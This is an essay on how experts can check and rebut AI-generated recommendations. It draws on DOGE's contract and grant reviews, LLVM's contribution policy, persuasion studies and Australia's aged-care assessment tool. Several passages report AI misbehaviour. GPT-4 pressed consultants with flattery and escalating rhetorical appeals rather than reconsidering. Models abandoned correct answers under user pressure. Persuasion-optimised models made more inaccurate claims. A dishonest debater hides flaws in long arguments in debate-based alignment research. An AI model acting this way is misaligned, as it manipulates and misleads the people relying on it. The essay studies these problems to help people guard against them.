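The script gave older OpenAI models only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words, and instructed them to spare work that directly supported patient care. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica describes a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had marked every field "not found" but still labeled the contract "munchable" because it found no evidence that the contract was essential. In effect, the department could cancel any contract whose opening pages didn't show it was needed. ProPublica found that Lavingia had corrected the prompt only for past errors in which the model had flagged too little.

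Staff had faced similar demands before the script existed. When DOGE picked out contracts to cancel earlier that year, employees sometimes had little time to defend them; one recalled having just a few hours. An internal email sent before the AI analysis limited each justification to 255 characters. ProPublica does not report whether these limits still applied when staff reviewed the script's list.

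A good answer can fit within a 255-character limit. The ceiling-lift contract explains in about 190 characters what the lifts are for and why someone has to maintain them. But a reply this short has no room for evidence, so it works only if the reader trusts the writer.

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that staff, including the career specialists responsible for each contract, reviewed every contract on the list before deciding which to cut. Lavingia said that staff also corrected the script's errors, such as valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department canceled at least two dozen flagged contracts, but that doesn't show that the script was the reason. Even if the reviews caught every mistake, 2,000 of them at an hour each would take one person about a year.

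### Humanities grants and a question to ChatGPT

Court records give a fuller account of another DOGE review in the same months. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, had asked its staff to rate existing grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration opposed. DOGE then ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), described how DOGE had chosen which grants to end.

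Justin Fox of DOGE took grants that the agency's staff had rated "not applicable" and pasted a short description of each into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with an explanation under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. The explanation mentioned only the industry's influence on officials and waste management, followed by "#DEI". Disputing such an explanation properly would have required reading the grant application, which neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh ever did.

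The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He replied that DOGE should spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

ChatGPT may have changed few of the outcomes. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, and another agency official testified that DOGE wanted to end any grant that didn't fit the new priorities, even if it had nothing to do with DEI. Better documentation can't help an expert change a decision that has already been made.

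In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The ruling therefore doesn't set a general standard for decisions made with AI, but it does place responsibility on DOGE. According to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, the government called ChatGPT an "intermediary step", and the court answered that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

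### A minimum file

A company can require a one-page file with every AI-endorsed conclusion that someone is supposed to act on, and return any conclusion without one before an expert has to read it. The file needs a named owner, the question as the proposer put it to the model, the sources the proposer has opened, the system's known error rates, and what would change the conclusion.

The owner is a person who will answer questions about the claims and take responsibility if they are wrong. This has to be whoever did the work. McDonald's name was at the bottom of the humanities termination letters, but DOGE staff had written and sent them. When the owner is named, the engineer knows whom to ask about claim seven, and the manager can't reply that the chatbot said so. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the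 tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

The next item is the question exactly as the manager typed it, with the model's version and any documents he gave it. If he wrote "make the case for dropping the smaller supplier", the engineer can see why the report has no arguments for keeping it. At Veterans Affairs, the prompt and code would have shown a reviewer that the model was given only the start of each contract. The manager should attach the whole conversation, since otherwise he could argue with the chatbot for an hour and submit only a neutral last question. For an older scoring algorithm, this item is the list of inputs used to calculate the score.

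Providing sources takes the most work. For each claim the recommendation depends on, the manager opens the document and records the page and sentence that support the claim. He would then discover that the audit doesn't exist, or that it lists no furnace. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations were among the more reliable ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, because they made checking easier.

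Error rates are useful only if they are specific. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In tasks from three fields, however, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail did help people catch its errors. The file should therefore include a result such as "wrong on 6 of 40 questions about plant equipment in our last test", not "AI can make mistakes". The company runs that test once for each model, and managers copy the result into the file. If nobody has tested the model on such questions, managers should note that in the file.

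The last item is hard to write well. "Unless the second plant can't take over" only denies claim seven. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose recording a concrete way the judgment could fail that involves a factor the original statement left out, such as "unless the castings need heat treatment that the second plant can't do". If the manager doesn't know whether the plant has a furnace, he records that as an open question and names the person who will find out. Li and Zhao offer this as a method for organizations to try and don't claim proven results. A manager who isn't a metallurgist may not think of heat treatment, but he can first ask the engineer what the plan depends on.

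For the supplier report, the work might look like this, with invented times:

| Item | Manager's time | What the engineer is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | 1 min | Finding out who will defend the claim |
| Question as put to the model | 2 min | Guessing what the chatbot knew |
| Sources for three decisive claims | 30 min | Searching for the documents |
| Known error rates | 5 min | Checking every claim equally closely |
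| What would change the conclusion | 10 min | Rebutting claims that don't affect the decision |
| Total | 48 min | |

Once the manager has supplied all this, the engineer has to respond. She should give grounds for doubting a particular claim, since a general distrust of chatbots gives the director nothing to check. Experts shouldn't win on impressions alone, because the hiring managers who overruled a test mostly made worse hires. The engineer also needs enough time to get the evidence. If the supplier's quality manager takes three days to answer, a two-day deadline ends the dispute before she can make her case.

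### Rules already in use

Open-source software projects have gone furthest in writing down such rules. LLVM, which makes tools for turning source code into runnable programs, managed without a formal policy until AI-assisted nuisance contributions increased during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may now use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to. They count as the author, must be able to answer questions, and should label contributions that contain substantial AI-generated content.

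The main test in LLVM's policy is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it, without first finding a bug. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion. The Challenger engineers were in almost the reverse position, because they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

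LLVM leaves maintainers to judge whether a contribution's value justifies the time needed to review it, and admits that nobody can make this judgment objectively. Maintainers know what reviewing takes because they do it, but they could also use the rule to turn away work they dislike. This risk is greater in a company because an expert may have a stake in the outcome. The engineer should be able to return a report that is missing items on the list, but the director should decide whether a complete report is worth the engineer's time.

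Courts enforce their rule after the fact. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with citations invented by AI, treating the errors as failures to check rather than excusable faults of the tool. The rule is easy to apply because a cited case either exists or doesn't. It is less effective when the case is real but doesn't support the argument. And by the time a judge imposes a penalty, someone else has already searched for the missing case. A company that relied on penalties alone would leave the engineer to do the same searching.

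Some companies regulate the text itself. The head of one technology recruiting firm, for example, banned AI-written internal messages. Such a ban spares colleagues some padded memos. But if it covers only unedited text, the manager can comply by rewriting claim seven in his own words without checking it. The engineer then has to rebut the same false claim with no sign of where it came from.

Scientists are debating how to shift the work back to authors. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began accepting computer science survey articles only after they had passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram of the argument that shows claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items and links those that support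 or contradict each other. A reader could check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument from prose.

Ma reasons that an author has to set out the structure only once, while without a blueprint every reader who checks the paper has to work it out again. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each careful reader one, it saves time overall only with more than ten such readers. A widely used paper may have hundreds, but the supplier report has two. The blueprint exists only as a prototype, and for most company decisions a one-page file is probably a better use of time.

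Ma argues that better AI won't solve the problem by itself, because people can always use a less reliable system to produce something that looks plausible. This is a serious problem for journals, which can't control what their authors use. A director has more control, since she can require a particular model and have the manager run an AI check before he circulates anything. As these checks improve, the file should take less time to prepare.

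### Delay, paperwork and concealment

Preparing the file slows down useful work, since most reports may be right. But in the earlier calculation, attaching sources and agreeing on the decisive claim cut a dispute from 5.5 hours to half an hour. If the file takes 48 minutes and saves five hours per dispute, it makes up for the time it takes once about one report in six leads to a dispute. A manager who writes ten reports a month would spend eight hours on files, and two disputes would be enough to recover that time. He would recover it sooner if opening the sources led him to delete false claims himself.

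Where disputes are rarer, the company should ask for less. A chatbot's suggestion for a slide layout needs no file. An owner and one source may be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse. The full file makes sense when a mistake would be expensive, as with dropping a supplier. When waiting is dangerous, the company can act first and ask for the file afterwards.

Another worry is that managers will have the chatbot write the file too, since it could produce a plausible paragraph on what would change the conclusion. The LLVM project partly addresses this by expecting contributors to answer questions about their work, and it objects when they pass a reviewer's comments to a language model. A director can likewise ask the manager to explain a particular claim in the meeting.

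She can also open one source at random in each report, which takes a few minutes. Suppose a manager never opens his sources, and one of the three in each report doesn't support its claim. She has a one-in-three chance of catching him with each report, and an 87% chance, or 1 − (2/3)⁵, of catching him at least once in five reports. This works only if being caught has consequences, such as having to get a colleague to check the sources of his next few reports.

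The objection about concealment is harder to answer. In the trust games described earlier, supervisors were far less likely to trust employees who had used AI, so a rule that adds paperwork only for AI users gives employees another reason to hide their use. Organizations may not disclose their AI use either. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from the investigative journalism network GIJN, reports that AI played a prominent, undisclosed role in choosing which Veterans Affairs contracts to cut, although Lavingia told ProPublica that he had posted a version of the script online in late March 2025.

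The wording of a rule can make this worse. An earlier draft of LLVM's policy described extractive contributions as ones generated with tool assistance or needing significant revision. asb (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, objected that this wording didn't capture the policy's intent. Read literally, it penalized anyone who admitted using a tool, however good the work. The published version asks for labels to help reviewers, and makes value the test of a contribution.

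A company can remove much of the incentive to hide AI use by asking for the same file whether a person or an AI wrote the report. An analyst's memo should also have an owner, sources that the owner has opened, and a statement of what would change its conclusion. A manager who hides his use of a chatbot then avoids supplying only the prompt and the error rate, which take seven of the 48 minutes. He still has to find a page showing that the second plant can do the work.

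Managers may also be less honest if they expect someone to use the file against them. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records of failure that name people make employees less willing to say what went wrong. The file needs a name while the decision is open because somebody has to answer for the decision. Once it is closed, the company can remove the name and keep the error and the model version for its statistics.

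## Writing a rebuttal that a manager can check

Once the manager has said where his claims come from, the engineer has until Wednesday to write an answer that the director can check without knowing any metallurgy. The director may spend ten minutes on it, so a large part of the engineer's work is deciding what to leave out.

### The procedure

1. Find the claim that the conclusion depends on. Ask of each claim whether the recommendation would survive if it were false. Suppose claim four says that the larger supplier delivers 98% of orders on time. If the true figure were 95%, the manager would still want to drop the smaller supplier, so the engineer can leave that claim alone. If the second plant can't take over production, relying on one supplier becomes much riskier. She should ask the manager now whether he agrees that claim seven is decisive, because that could save an argument on Thursday.
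2. Ask for the source. "Where does claim seven come from?" is enough. If the manager names a document, she can open it at the right page. If he has none, she can tell the director so, and where the company requires sources she may not need to do anything else.
3. Check the claim outside the chat. She can read the last audit, write to the supplier or ask a colleague who has visited the plant. She should also look for facts that would prove her wrong, such as a recent furnace purchase.
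4. State the error so that the director can verify it in minutes. One fact on one attached page is best. If the engineer writes that she has known the supplier for years, the director can only decide whether to trust her. If she attaches an equipment list, the director can look for the furnace herself.
5. Say what follows if the director accepts the point. She may agree that the plant has no furnace without seeing why that matters.
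6. Stop. The engineer can send the manager any smaller corrections separately. If she puts them in the same note, he can answer the easy ones, and the meeting may never get to claim seven.

If several claims look doubtful, she needs an order in which to check them. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, d the chance that the recommendation falls if it is, and t the minutes needed to check it. She should start with the claim that has the highest value of

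q × d ÷ t

Suppose she thinks claim seven is 70% likely to be false, the recommendation is 90% likely to fall if it is, and checking takes 30 minutes. Multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by the minutes gives 0.021. Suppose claim four is 50% likely to be false and takes only ten minutes to check, but the recommendation is just 5% likely to fall if it is false. That gives 0.0025, so she should check claim seven first even though it takes three times as long.

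Sometimes a recommendation has two reasons, and either one is enough to justify it. If the smaller supplier were also about to close, the company would have to replace it no matter what the second plant could do. The engineer should then say that claim seven is wrong but the company still needs a new second supplier.

### The finished rebuttal

Her note to the director takes about 100 words:

> Claim seven says the supplier's second plant could take over full production within two weeks. Our castings need heat treatment, and that plant had no furnace for it at our last audit, in March. The full equipment list is on the attached page 14. The supplier may have bought a furnace since then, so I asked its quality manager on Monday and expect an answer on Friday. Without a furnace, the second plant can't replace the main one, and if we dropped the smaller supplier, a stoppage at the main plant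 would leave us with no castings. I recommend keeping both suppliers until the quality manager answers.

The director can check the main fact in about two minutes. The engineer doesn't mention that a chatbot wrote the report, because that has no bearing on whether the plant has a furnace. She does say that the audit may be out of date. She would look careless if she left that out and the manager then found a purchase order from June. She asks only for a short delay, which the director can accept more easily than a permanent refusal.

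A note this easy to check also helps an expert whom the director doesn't know well. In Kuhle's model of busy readers, with the same values as before, reducing the effort of checking from 0.3 to 0.05 widens the range of reputations at which checking is worthwhile from 0.30–0.85 to 0.05–0.975. The director would then check a newcomer's objection instead of ignoring it, and a trusted colleague's instead of accepting it unread.

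If the manager replies that the second plant would send its castings out for heat treatment, the engineer can ask him which firm would do the work and how many castings it could treat each week, rather than research this herself. If he can name a firm with enough capacity, she should say that her conclusion was wrong, even though she was right about the furnace.

### Why arguing with the chatbot is a poor method

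If the engineer types into the manager's chat that the second plant has no furnace, the chatbot's reply won't be evidence about what equipment the plant has. Chatbots sometimes defend wrong answers and sometimes abandon right ones, so even a retraction wouldn't help the director check her claim.

The best-known evidence of chatbots defending their answers comes from Boston Consulting Group, where consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's suggestions.

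When consultants first questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, its replies gave more statistics in favor of the recommendation. When the consultants pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If they still objected, the replies used a wider range of appeals, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

The researchers sorted these appeals into the three types from Aristotle's work on rhetoric. Appeals to credibility included conspicuous calculations and apologies that treated errors as minor. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures that fitted the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion included praise for the consultant's judgment and talk of what "we" had worked out together. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and companies to run separate AI reviewers.

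Downes (2026) objects that the study used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and doubts that its task has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable opinion, as a business student might against a professor. However, the task closely resembles the brand-strategy case in the earlier experiment at the same firm, where graders counted one answer as correct and most consultants without AI found it. Downes also points out that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally imitate a person defending one.

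A more serious problem is that Walsh describes no control group. Replies might grow longer and more flattering in any conversation of 60 prompts, whether or not the user objects. Researchers would have to compare these consultants with others who kept talking to GPT-4 without challenging it. They would also need to know how often it stuck to right answers, as a good adviser should. The study's size is also unclear. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check the answers.

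In other experiments, models changed their answers easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured how often this happened on test questions when a user pressed the models over three turns. When the user merely repeated the objection, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed 78% of their wrong answers but also 32% of their right ones. Seven small open models changed 84% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones.

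These rates determine how strongly a retraction suggests that the answer was wrong. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong and one of the two OpenAI models retracts it, the chance that it was wrong rises from 50% to 78 ÷ (78 + 32), or 71%. With the small models, it rises only to 53%. Giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini evidence instead of repeating the objection made them retract both wrong and right answers about eight percentage points more often, so their retractions were no more informative. Newer models may retract answers less readily, but an engineer who gets a retraction from any model still has to show the director the audit.

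Radiologists have a similar problem with AI tools that give a result without reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, 2022) studied three departments of a large US hospital. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgments, and they did so by working out how those results related to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments left the results out.

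The engineer can likewise ask what would have to be true for claim seven to be right. The plant would need a furnace or an outside firm to do the heat treatment, and she can check for both without opening the chat.

### Why long answers full of facts persuade

People often take the number of facts in a long answer as a sign that it is right. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

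The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

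The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation compared with about one, so an expert correcting them all would have about seven times as many to rebut.

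The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of packing in as many claims as possible. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, finds these results reassuring because they suggest that people respond more to evidence and argument than to psychological tricks. He also expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

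That would protect the director only if she could recognize unreliable claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) that people largely couldn't. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

The same study set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could prepare in advance, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

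The coached debaters tried to catch up by making 54% more claims than before, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. An engineer who answers a long report with a long memo is therefore competing on volume, where AI has the biggest advantage. She does better when the director only has to compare one claim with one document.

These were conversations between strangers about political opinions, and the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. A director who has worked with the engineer for years may give her more weight than participants gave to a stranger, but the director has to decide on Thursday, while the report is still fresh in mind.

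The supplier dispute is more like a quiz with right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade quiz takers to choose particular answers, some right and some wrong, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. They also paid quiz takers for correct answers.

| Who advised the quiz takers | Correct when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
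|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude helped more than the paid humans when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant advantage over humans overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude benefited from words of complete certainty such as "totally", but in the debater study, AI used fewer such words than people did, and the number of claims accounted for much of its advantage.

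Claude's advantage shrank by about one percentage point with each question. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards, with compliance falling from 73% to 61%. This finding is exploratory, but it could explain why people noticed errors here and not in the political conversations. They may recognize an unreliable adviser when they already know the right answer. The director doesn't know whether the second plant has a furnace, so she has no such warning until the engineer shows her the equipment list. Unlike the quiz takers, who weren't allowed to search the web, she can open an attachment to check.

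In the 19-model experiments, talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about nine points, compared with 6.1 for reading a 200-word message from it. The manager may therefore be more convinced after an hour with the chatbot than the director is after reading its report. This is another reason for the engineer to address her note to the director rather than try to convince the manager first.

### When nobody can find the flaw

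The engineer can follow this procedure only if she can find the error. Suppose the manager's chatbot instead produces a 40-step plan for moving production to the second plant in two weeks. The engineer knows of no plant that has made such a move in under two months, so she is confident that something in the plan is wrong, but every step looks reasonable to her.

Researchers who study debate between AI systems call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. They hope that a person could judge a question too hard to judge alone by watching two AI systems argue about it and point out each other's mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither has enough computation to find the flaw. In early designs, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest debater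 would lose because it couldn't say which answer was false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the burden of proof stays with whoever made the long argument.

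The engineer can borrow this. If she gives each of the 40 steps a 98% chance of working and the steps are independent, the whole plan has a chance of

0.98⁴⁰ = 45%

The expert can tell the director that the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed without saying where it would fail. The manager then has to show which of the expert's estimates is too low.

Her 45% is fragile, however. If each step had a 99.5% chance of working instead, the plan would have an 82% chance, and nobody can judge a step in a factory plan that finely. The steps may also depend on each other. The plan's chance is 98% if they all succeed or fail together, but only 20% if no two ever fail together.

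The new debate design is only sure to be useful if arguments are stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat wrong arguments, but correct ones may also lose. In an office, an expert could use the same method to block any long plan she disliked.

The engineer should therefore use the calculation as a reason to ask for better evidence, not as proof that the plan will fail. She could ask whether the supplier has ever moved production between its plants and, if so, how long it took. The director would learn more from one past transfer that took nine weeks than from an argument over 40 probabilities. The manager could also arrange a trial run of a few castings at the second plant.

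### How certain to sound

An expert who admits doubt may look weaker beside a confident report. Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell studied how two urban planning organizations in the western US dealt with this problem. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that draws on machine learning to predict the effects of planning policies 20 years ahead. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes the research, which included 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

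Planners at an organization the researchers call Ocean showed the public detailed 3D graphics and talked about what "will happen". People came to treat the predictions as reality and saw little need for the planners. Planners at the other organization, Mountain, kept their influence. They used plainer charts, left out detail that the predictions couldn't support, and presented the model as one aid to their judgment.

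The study covers only two organizations, so something else may explain the difference. It also measures whether planners kept their authority, not whether they made good decisions. An expert could protect her position by being vague about everything, and the director would learn nothing from her.

The sample rebuttal avoids this by stating exactly what the engineer checked and what she doesn't know. She says that the March audit lists no furnace, but that the supplier may have bought one since. She also names the person who can settle the question and the day she expects his answer. If she had written only "There may be some concerns about the second plant's capabilities," she would have sounded just as modest but given the director nothing to check.

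She also doesn't replace the report's two-week estimate with her own. If she wrote that the changeover would take eight weeks, the manager could reasonably ask how she knew, and she would have to defend a number her argument doesn't need.

### Using AI to write the rebuttal

The engineer can use a chatbot too, but it may save her less time than she expects. In the earlier 5.5-hour dispute, most of the time went on checking and the meeting, and writing took one hour. If a chatbot cut the writing to ten minutes, the dispute would still take 4 hours and 40 minutes.

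An AI-written rebuttal can also make the dispute longer. Suppose the engineer's chatbot produces a memo with 20 claims, and the manager pastes it into his own chatbot and sends back 20 more. With the original twelve, the director now has 52 claims to check, which would take 13 hours at 15 minutes each. She won't do that, and the engineer and the manager may not have read their own documents closely either, so all three could easily lose track of the furnace itself. The director will probably side with whoever she trusts more, or ask a chatbot which of them is right, as some people did in the dispute over OpenAI's proof about Connes's conjecture.

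Asking an AI for the most persuasive rebuttal possible is particularly unwise. In the 19-model experiments, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to persuade with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Newer models may do better. Still, a single invented fact in the engineer's memo would let the manager dismiss the rest, and she would have left him the kind of checking she objected to doing herself.

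It is safer for her to find the evidence first and write the main point in her own words before using a chatbot. The chatbot can then shorten the note, point out terms a director might not know, or suggest how the manager is likely to reply. The suggestion about sending castings out for heat treatment would be useful to have before the meeting. Once the chatbot has edited the note, she should compare it with her draft and delete any facts it added, which takes a minute or two for 100 words.

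The director can discourage long exchanges by giving both sides the same limit, such as one page with the decisive source attached. In the debater study, AI lost its advantage over coached experts once it had to write at human length and speed. A page limit restricts only length, but it leaves the director with few enough claims to check the important ones herself.

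## Setting the rules for overriding an AI result

The engineer's note can work because the director is free to set the chatbot's report aside. Many people who work with scoring algorithms don't have that freedom. An override is a decision to replace an AI or algorithmic result with a different one. An organization can forbid overrides, refer them to someone more senior, require written reasons, or allow them freely and audit a sample later.

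### Four rules for the same 1,000 decisions

In the earlier example, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and the expert gets 100 others wrong, so they disagree 150 times. Suppose the expert feels sure in 60 of those disagreements and is right in 40 of them. She feels unsure in the other 90 and is right in 10 of those.

If she can escalate, she takes the 60 cases to a senior reviewer who always finds the right answer, and each one takes two hours of their combined time. If she only has to write down her reasons, she spends 15 minutes on each of the same 60 cases and her answer stands. If she can override the AI freely, she follows her own judgment all 150 times. The company later spends two hours checking each of 30 randomly chosen overrides and reverses the bad ones.

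| Rule | AI errors left | Errors the expert adds | Total errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Escalation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| Written reasons | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Free override, 30 audited | 0 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

These numbers are invented, and a better expert would change the ranking of these rules. If the AI made the 100 errors and the expert made the 50, letting the expert override freely would leave at most 50 errors even without an audit, while banning overrides would leave 100.

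Banning overrides takes none of the expert's time, but every AI error takes effect, and anyone harmed by one has to complain. A ban suits decisions where experts' overrides mostly make the results worse, or where treating similar cases the same way matters more than getting each one right. People also need somewhere else to appeal.

Escalation is the hardest rule for the expert because she has to persuade a superior. With the personal stakes assumed earlier, she would object only when her chance of being right was above 62.5%, so she escalates the 60 cases and keeps quiet about the 90, which lets through the ten AI errors among them. In the table, escalation takes 105 hours more than written reasons and leaves 20 fewer errors, so it is the better choice if the decision can wait and an error loses the company more than about five hours.

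When experts must give written reasons for overriding the AI, some of their mistakes still get through, because nobody checks their answers before they take effect. This rule suits experts who can point to a fact the AI lacked. When experts can override freely and are audited later, more of their mistakes get through than under any other rule, at least until the audit. This makes sense when the expert has a better record than the AI or when waiting is dangerous. The audit is useful only if someone can later establish who was right.

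### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia has the best-documented recent example of a ban on overrides. Older people who want subsidized care at home first talk to a trained assessor, who enters information about their mobility, cognition and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that the tool scores these answers and applies rules to put each person in one of eight funding classifications. A second official, the delegate, makes the formal decision. Since November 1, 2025, neither the assessor nor the delegate has been able to change the classification for ongoing home support, even when they think it is clinically wrong.

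The tool is a rules-based algorithm, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. It therefore belongs with the older scoring algorithms.

#### The override that disappeared

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had promised assessors an override. Assessors also had one in 2022, during a small trial in which actors played the older people. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

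Assessors got the detailed instructions much later. Papers that the department released show that it published a revised manual on October 31, 2025, the day before the new system began. The manual still allowed overrides for short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and for moves into residential care. It instructed assessors not to use an override to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. In *Dot points on override*, an internal email released with the papers, Blackwood (2026) explains that delegates legally decide on classifications but must use the methods that the rules prescribe.

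At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. An official replied that they check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly and whether the answers describe the person accurately. Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields during an assessment, which can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The notes help with the person's support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them, so if an assessor learns something important that the set questions don't cover, writing it down won't change the funding.

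#### The department's case

The department argues mainly for consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors placed about 20–25% of people in the highest old funding level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed.

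The gap between 25% and 60% suggests that assessors applied different standards, although some areas may also have had sicker residents. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since some people may not have been able to find a care worker. There is also good reason to limit an assessor's discretion, because the total budget is limited and she sees only the person in front of her, not the others who may get less if she is generous.

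But a consistent classification can still be wrong. If the rules underrate the needs of people with dementia, they will do so in every town. According to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite, the tool combines 11 separately validated assessments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. The critique adds that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people go on to use.

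The department has responded that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, which it collected in a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, and its review was released with Blackwood's email. Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for a system that would operate alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. The consultancy considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. The review did not cover whether the tool would work well enough to remove that person.

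Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3% of the 22,000 participants (about 660 people) had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. The total of 22,000 therefore overstates the evidence behind the algorithm for some of the people with the greatest needs.

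According to Liao, officials also said in the Senate that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. This is consistent with the department's account, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and gathered data but didn't test what would happen once the final algorithm set people's funding and nobody could correct it.

#### The requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to review it. By early June 2026, officials had received 989 requests since November and finalized 606. They received 170 in all of 2024–25, so requests were arriving at about ten times the 2024–25 monthly rate.

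Of the 606 requests, the department upheld the original decision in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132, or 59% of those 224 cases. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These categories leave 65 requests unexplained.

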